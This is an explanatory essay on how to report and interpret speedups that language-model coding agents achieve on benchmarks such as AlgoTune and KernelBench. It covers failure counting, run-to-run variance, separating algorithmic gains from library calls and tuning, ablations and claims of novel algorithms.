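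Benchmark designers also have to decide what counts as a failure. In the newer version of *Accelerate Bench*, Anthropic's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's runs, apparently because the tasks resembled cybersecurity or biology work. Liu and colleagues count these as failures:

| Agent | Average runtime saved | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.07x | 3.83x |
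| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 2.46x | 3.94x |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without the stopped runs | 65.6% | 2.91x | about 4.5x |

The second row is the relevant one for someone choosing an agent, because a blocked run is as useless to them as a wrong program. The third row is better evidence of how well the model optimizes, although it covers only 29 tasks and isn't strictly comparable with the first.

### What to publish

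A table of the baseline and new runtimes for every task is the most useful thing a paper can publish. Readers can use it to compute any of the three means, draw the fast_p curve and look for speedups that seem too large. They can also apply their own weights. For example, if a company spends 90% of its computing time on a task with a 1.1x speedup and 10% on one with a 100x speedup, its total speedup is 1 / (0.9/1.1 + 0.1/100), or 1.22x, which it couldn't work out from an average over the whole suite.

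The table should include the failed tasks and mark them as failed. The paper should state next to any single score whether failures were left out, counted as 0x or counted as 1x, and whether programs slower than the baseline kept their measured speedup. If a score covers only correct programs, the paper should also report the share of tasks solved.

Reports should also give the number of attempts alongside the score, because the fastest of five programs will usually beat a single one. Ouyang and colleagues include this number in the score's name, so fast_p@10 means the best of ten attempts.

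Repeating the whole experiment shows how much of a lead is luck. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview three times each on the newer version of their benchmark. The share of runtime saved had a standard deviation across runs of 2.5 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. In the runs that counted for the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra led by 2.0 points, which is less than either standard deviation.

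## Do the gains come from new algorithms or from library calls and tuning?

A table of runtimes shows how much faster each program became, but not why. A 10x speedup could come from a method nobody had thought of, a textbook method the original programmer ignored, or a call to a faster library. These differences matter for judging whether language models can invent algorithms, though not to a user who only wants the answer sooner.

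### Five sources of gain

A program can become faster in at least five ways:

- A new algorithm reaches the answer in fewer or cheaper steps than any published method.
- A known better algorithm also saves steps, but textbooks or papers already describe it.
- Use of structure means skipping work that this particular task makes unnecessary, such as multiplying by zeros.
- A library or compiler call hands the work to code that specialists have already tuned.
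- Fusion and micro-tuning keep the arithmetic and change how the hardware carries it out.

AlgoTune and KernelBench offer measured cases of all but the new algorithm, for which neither has a clear example:

| Source of gain | Case | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Known better algorithm | 2D convolution, AlgoTune | 46x to 185x |
| Use of structure | Product with a diagonal matrix, KernelBench | 13x |
| Library call | CP-SAT solver instead of CBC, AlgoTune | 1.69x |
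| Fusion | GELU in a single kernel, KernelBench | 8.5x |

The convolution figures come from SEDIMA, which doesn't explain how those programs work. They probably use Fourier transforms, since *DeltaEvolve* reports that its search on the same task replaced SciPy's direct method with Fourier transforms and then tuned the memory layout and the planning of the transforms.

The idea for the solver swap came from an earlier problem. Abaskohi and colleagues explain that their system's memory held a lesson from a scheduling task, where replacing CBC with CP-SAT had cut the solver's time. The lesson included advice to convert fractions to whole numbers. The model matched the structure of the scheduling task to that of choosing facilities and applied the advice. This is useful transfer between problems, but the search did not have to discover that CP-SAT suits yes-or-no decisions.

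The diagonal product is the only algorithmic improvement that Ouyang and colleagues single out in the first KernelBench results. Their other examples are fused kernels, such as one with a 2.6x speedup on a matrix multiplication followed by a division, a sum and a scaling, and kernels that keep data in fast on-chip memory, such as one with a 2.8x speedup on cosine similarity. They also report a 2.9x speedup from a fused GELU kernel. GPT-5.5's 8.5x was measured in a later test on a newer GPU, so neither number shows how much fusing GELU helps in general.

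### Stanford's kernels from May 2025

Some of the strongest early results on KernelBench tasks came from tuning. Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang (2025), in *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)*, set out to produce training data and ended up with kernels that rivalled PyTorch's own. Their system asked OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe optimization ideas in plain language, turned each idea into several programs, and used the fastest ones to start the next round. The kernels use plain CUDA, without libraries such as CUTLASS. On an L40S, they reached these speedups:

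| Task | Speedup over PyTorch |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, 4,096 by 4,096 | 1.01x |
| Softmax | 1.12x |
| Convolution | 1.80x |
| Convolution, ReLU and max pooling | 2.90x |
| LayerNorm | 4.84x |

The 1.01x speedup on matrix multiplication is impressive even though it saves almost no time, because the baseline is cuBLAS. The LayerNorm speedup is less impressive. The input contains only 16 examples, each with about 4.2 million numbers to normalize together. If PyTorch assigns each example to one block of threads, most of the GPU sits idle, and a kernel that splits each example across several blocks can easily be faster.

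The post also prints the steps of a search on a convolution that takes PyTorch 1.41 milliseconds:

| Round | Idea | Runtime (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain CUDA version | 7.02 |
| 1 | Load unchanging data through a read-only cache | 7.54 |
| 2 | Turn the convolution into a 16-bit matrix multiplication on Tensor Cores | 3.46 |
| 3 | Load data while calculating | 3.67 |
| 4 | Start again from an existing matrix multiplication kernel | 3.46 |
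| 5 | Calculate memory positions once and reuse them | 1.91 |
| 6 | Do the same for a further set of positions | 1.37 |

Ouyang and colleagues call the change in round 2 algorithmic. It's a standard technique that arranges the multiplications so that the Tensor Cores can do them, without reducing their number. It also lowers the precision, which the test's tolerance of 0.01 allows. Rounds 0 to 4 made the kernel about twice as fast. Reusing the calculated positions then made it another 2.5 times as fast, and it overtook PyTorch only after that.

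The researchers wrote the idea for round 4 themselves and supplied a matrix multiplication kernel that their system had generated earlier. The result is evidence that models can carry out expert-level tuning, but it doesn't show that they would have found the same optimizations without help.

### One program, several labels

These categories overlap. A Fourier convolution is a better algorithm, but a programmer can get it from SciPy with a single call. The same is true of the other two large speedups in the first table:

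| Supplied code | One-line replacement |
|---|---|
| `convolve2d(A, B)` | `fftconvolve(A, B)` |
| `torch.diag(A) @ B` | `A[:, None] * B` |
| GELU as seven separate operations | `gelu(x, approximate="tanh")` |

The second replacement multiplies each row of B by one number, as the generated kernel does. The third calls a GELU kernel that PyTorch already includes. In each case, a model can get a large speedup either by writing new low-level code or by knowing the right function, and readers can't tell which from the speedup.

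Large systems mix library calls and new code even within one program. Luo and colleagues describe a mixture-of-experts kernel with three ways to multiply matrices: NVIDIA's CUTLASS library, the agents' own version, and cuBLAS for very large inputs. On long texts, CUTLASS is 2% to 7% faster than the agents' version. In the slowest test case, two CUTLASS multiplications take 983 of the 1,262 microseconds. The agents decided what to compute and when, but library code accounted for 78% of that runtime.

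Their kernel for selecting the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens exploits the structure of its input and is also tuned to the hardware. In one batch of four texts, three are short enough for every token to qualify, so the kernel scores only the fourth. Its other gains came from tuning, such as adding an unused column to an array so that threads don't wait for the same part of on-chip memory.

### Does the gain grow with the input?

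Timing both programs on inputs of increasing size can separate some of these sources. If the new program does the same steps faster, the speedup stays about level. If it needs fewer steps, the speedup usually grows. Suppose the old program takes n² steps and the new one takes n · log₂n. The gain is then

n² / (n · log₂n) = n / log₂n

Going from n² steps to n log₂ n steps cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 102 at n = 1,024 (1,024 / 10) and about 186 at n = 2,048 (2,048 / 11). A program that still took n² steps but ran each one 8.5 times as fast would gain 8.5x at both sizes.

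AlgoTune's convolution task, in which n sets the size of both matrices, shows the same pattern in its estimated operation counts:

| n | Direct method (millions) | Fourier method (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72 | 8.4 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,152 | 38 | 30 |
| 20 | 18,432 | 169 | 109 |

The ratio of operation counts changes so quickly with n that a different choice of n could explain the gap between SMCEvolve's and SEDIMA's speedups on this task, although runtime doesn't depend only on operation counts.

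The test should start at input sizes large enough that fixed costs, such as kernel launches, don't hide the trend. Caches can also make a constant-factor gain look like an algorithmic one. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), a language model chose loop transformations for 150 program and input-size combinations from PolyBench, a suite of small numerical programs. The geometric mean speedup was about 2.7x, and a tenth of the cases exceeded 23x. Larger inputs often gave higher speedups, although reordering a loop doesn't reduce its arithmetic. This is probably because small arrays fit in the cache whatever the loop order, while large ones must be processed in blocks that fit. Such gains should level off once the data is much larger than every cache, whereas an algorithmic gain of n / log₂n keeps growing. Timing several doublings of the input size, or counting operations directly, would distinguish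 the two.

A real change of algorithm can also fail the test. On the least-squares tasks in *RL4RLA*, the model replaced SciPy's general solver with a Cholesky factorization of a much smaller system. For a tall matrix, both methods take time roughly proportional to the number of rows times the square of the number of columns. The Cholesky method has a smaller constant factor, so its speedup stays about the same as rows are added.

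A speedup that grows with input size doesn't show that the algorithm is new either. Scaling rows instead of doing a full multiplication by a diagonal matrix avoids multiplying by zeros, which is not a new idea. Full multiplication takes time proportional to n³ and row scaling takes time proportional to n², so a 13x speedup would still become roughly 26x on a matrix twice as wide.

### Giving the baseline the same tools

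An ablation removes one component to see how much of the result depends on it. The easiest ablation for a speedup is to give the baseline the same library, compiler or number format as the new program and time both again. Any remaining gain must come from other changes.

The Stanford post's kernel combining convolution, ReLU and max pooling was 2.90 times as fast as eager PyTorch and 1.89 times as fast as the same PyTorch code under torch.compile. The compiler alone therefore gave a speedup of 2.90 / 1.89, or 1.53x, and the search contributed the remaining 1.89x. The TF32 baseline in KernelBench-Verified similarly isolates the effect of number format. On Level 2, it cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, so the original baseline's number format accounted for the whole apparent gain.

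An ablation for the diagonal product and GELU would time the one-line replacements. Both operations are memory-bound, and the replacements read and write the same data as the generated kernels, so I expect most of the 13x and 8.5x speedups to disappear.

For convolution, AlgoTune offers a rough test of whether gains come from a new algorithm. In `fft_convolution`, which convolves two lists of numbers, the reference already uses Fourier transforms, and SEDIMA's programs achieved no speedup. When the baseline used the direct method, they achieved at least 46x. However, SMCEvolve reports a 19.9x speedup on `fft_convolution`, which a switch to Fourier transforms can't explain because the reference already uses them.

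The speedup credited to each of two optimizations can depend on the order in which they are applied. In the earlier example of a 10-millisecond program, TF32 cuts the matrix multiplication from 8 milliseconds to 1. If fusion cuts the other 2 milliseconds to 0.5, it gives a 2x speedup when TF32 is already on, but only 1.18x when fusion is applied first. Both figures are correct, so a paper that credits fusion with a share of the gain should state which optimizations were already on.

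Ablations can also explain slowdowns. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's three-layer network with pre-transposed weights ran at 0.26 times PyTorch's speed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the time spent copying the weights and the loss of an optimized path in cuBLAS. But the printed code prepares the weights once, before any timed run, and still calls a tuned library for its multiplications. Adding the bias in a separate step takes a little time, but hardly enough to make the program four times as slow.

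The number format is a more likely cause. The baseline used TF32, and Gemini's program may have run its multiplications in full FP32, as GPT-5.5's program for Problem 94 probably did. Running Gemini's program again with TF32 switched on would show whether this was the cause. The transposition was useless but harmless if the runtime then matched PyTorch's, and harmful if the program stayed slow. Zhang and colleagues describe such misplaced optimizations as a common failure.

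### Is the method new?

Neither timing test can show that an algorithm is new. A reviewer has to check that by comparing the program with earlier code and papers. If the same method appears there, the algorithm is not new, but a search that finds nothing leaves some doubt because the model may have learned the method from a source the reviewer missed.

Later papers suggest that the gains on AlgoTune come from known methods. In *SMCEvolve*, Jiang and colleagues describe the reference implementations of their eight tasks as typically thin wrappers around SciPy or LAPACK. A search can beat such a wrapper by removing its overhead, calling a more suitable routine, or switching to another textbook method. Writing a faster version of the underlying routine is much harder, as the speedups of 1.01x to 1.04x on matrix multiplication suggest.

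*RL4RLA* tested whether AlgoTuner would find randomized algorithms. These can solve large least-squares problems quickly by compressing the matrix with random combinations of its rows, a step called sketching. On the paper's five tasks, AlgoTuner produced only conventional solvers without randomness. However, the model was GPT-4o with 20 iterations per task, and a newer model with a larger budget might do better. A conventional solver may also have been the right choice for a matrix with only 50 columns.

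When agents can search the web, the source of an idea is sometimes recorded. Luo and colleagues gave their agents notes on CUDA, and after repeated failures another agent looked up references, such as the kernel collections DeepGEMM, FlashInfer and RadiK. The finished top-2,048 kernel selects its tokens with a radix method, which sorts numbers by groups of bits. The agents adapted known methods to a new chip and an exact specification, and Luo and colleagues don't claim that the agents invented any.

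### What models change in practice

Single examples can't show how often each source of gain occurs. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 searches by four search programs, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The searches used five models on 16 tasks, six from mathematics and ten from programming contests. A language model then sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine types, and an edit could belong to several.

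The most frequent type of edit was changing numerical settings, but the edits most likely to raise the score brought in an external library, made the code more efficient or changed the program's overall structure. About 30% of the lines the searches added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

The result on libraries is the least certain. The language model and a human reviewer chose exactly the same labels for 74.5% of a sample of 200 edits, and Pelleriti and colleagues say the external library label was the one where agreement failed. The tasks also reward better solutions rather than shorter runtimes, so the proportions could differ on AlgoTune or KernelBench.

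Their software includes an ablation that would suit speedup benchmarks. It takes one program from the middle of a search, uses a language model to mark the adjustable numbers, and tries 24 settings with a standard optimizer. If this recovers most of the search's final gain, the later rounds were mainly tuning. If not, the structure of the code must have mattered.

Evidence from GPU kernels also suggests that gains come from small changes. Luo and colleagues found that their agents kept making incremental adjustments after progress had stopped, and often proposed a radical redesign only when a person pushed them. The large speedups came from many specialised changes added together. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result from another benchmark, KernelBenchX, where repeated revision often repaired a kernel without making it faster. This is consistent with DeepSeek R1's results on KernelBench.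 Within ten rounds, it wrote a working kernel for more than 90% of Level 1 tasks, but at most 43% of its kernels beat PyTorch.

Models can apply a more ambitious technique if they see an example. When Ouyang and colleagues put sample kernels in the KernelBench prompt, o1 used tiling on 77% of the Level 1 matrix multiplications and wrote faster kernels than it had without the examples. These kernels were still slower than PyTorch, and o1 beat PyTorch on a smaller share of tasks overall because the more complex code failed more often.

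The programs that Shetty and colleagues examined by hand from GSO's repository tasks range from algorithmic improvements, such as o4-mini's counter for TIFF images, to shortcuts, such as o4-mini's NumPy change. The counter's 4.2x speedup should grow with the number of images.

A change of algorithm doesn't guarantee a measurable gain. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) reports a manual review of 308 tasks from existing benchmarks on which the runtime did not differ significantly from that of the standard solution. Of these, 183 (59%) involved a change of algorithm. One possible reason is that the test inputs were small, since replacing n² steps with n · log₂n saves little when n is 10. The review covered only tasks without a significant difference, so it can't show how often better algorithms help.

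### Where new algorithms have appeared

The clearest claims of new algorithms come from problems that count steps instead of measuring time. Matrix multiplication is the classic case. Strassen's method from 1969 multiplies two 2 by 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applied to blocks within blocks, it saves another eighth each time the matrix doubles in width. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix allows 12 such halvings, so the number of multiplications falls by a factor of

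(8/7)¹² = 5.0

The extra additions and memory traffic in Strassen's matrix multiplication algorithm make it worthwhile to stop after a few levels of recursion, and two levels give a speedup of at most 1.31x. Switching an A100 to TF32 gives up to 8x with one line of code. The size of a speedup is therefore a poor guide to how original the idea behind it was.

AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, searched for matrix-multiplication schemes like Strassen's by treating them as ways to break a three-dimensional table of numbers into as few simple pieces as possible. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps those that score well, so it can search for mathematical constructions as well as faster code. Pelleriti and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve and the earlier FunSearch with establishing the approach that OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve follow.

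In 2026, Guo and colleagues claimed several discoveries by EPOCH, the search system they tested on AlgoTune. They treat benchmark speed and discovery as separate questions, and present the discoveries in ten case studies. In one, EPOCH produced a procedure that finds the median of 23 numbers with 54 comparisons, which they describe as a record. Sorting all 23 numbers would take at least 75 comparisons in the worst case. In another, it reduced the number of T gates, a resource-intensive operation in quantum computing, in a circuit for the AES cipher by 14.1% compared with the optimizer PyZX.

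It also improved eleven upper bounds on border rank, the fewest multiplications needed to get arbitrarily close to the exact result. These bounds apply to number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, so they don't directly speed up ordinary floating-point calculations.

If the claims are correct, they are stronger evidence of invention than any AlgoTune speedup, because each can be compared with a published record. But none of them is a speedup in the benchmarks' sense, which is a reduction in runtime. A procedure with the fewest comparisons may branch in ways that slow the processor down, and a library sort that uses vector instructions could easily finish sooner. Someone would still have to tune the procedure to produce faster code.

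### Is a library call a good answer?

From an engineer's point of view, a speedup from a library call is usually a real improvement. A library has been tested for years, and its maintainers will adapt it to the next chip. If a model replaces 50 lines of slow code with one call, the user gets a program that is faster and easier to read. Avoiding the library to look more original would be bad engineering. The mixture-of-experts kernel, for example, would have been slower on long texts without CUTLASS. Choosing the right call can also take skill, as the switch from CBC to CP-SAT shows.

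The same library call is weak evidence of discovery, because the library's developers did the hard part and the model may have seen the replacement many times in training. A benchmark whose reference solutions are easy to replace with existing tools mainly tests whether a model knows those tools. That is worth measuring, but a high score doesn't imply that the model could improve the tools.

Many of PyTorch's fastest routines are closed-source, and Ouyang and colleagues also argue in KernelBench that an open kernel written from scratch with similar speed would be useful in itself. By that standard, the Stanford matrix multiplication is valuable at 1.01x, while a call to cuBLAS at the same speed adds nothing.

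A benchmark can serve both purposes if it reports two speedups for each task. The first would compare the model's program with the supplied code and allow any library, since this is the speedup a user cares about. The second would compare it with the best program an expert could assemble from existing library calls. A model that scored well above 1x on the second would have done something the libraries don't already offer, and its program would be worth reading closely.
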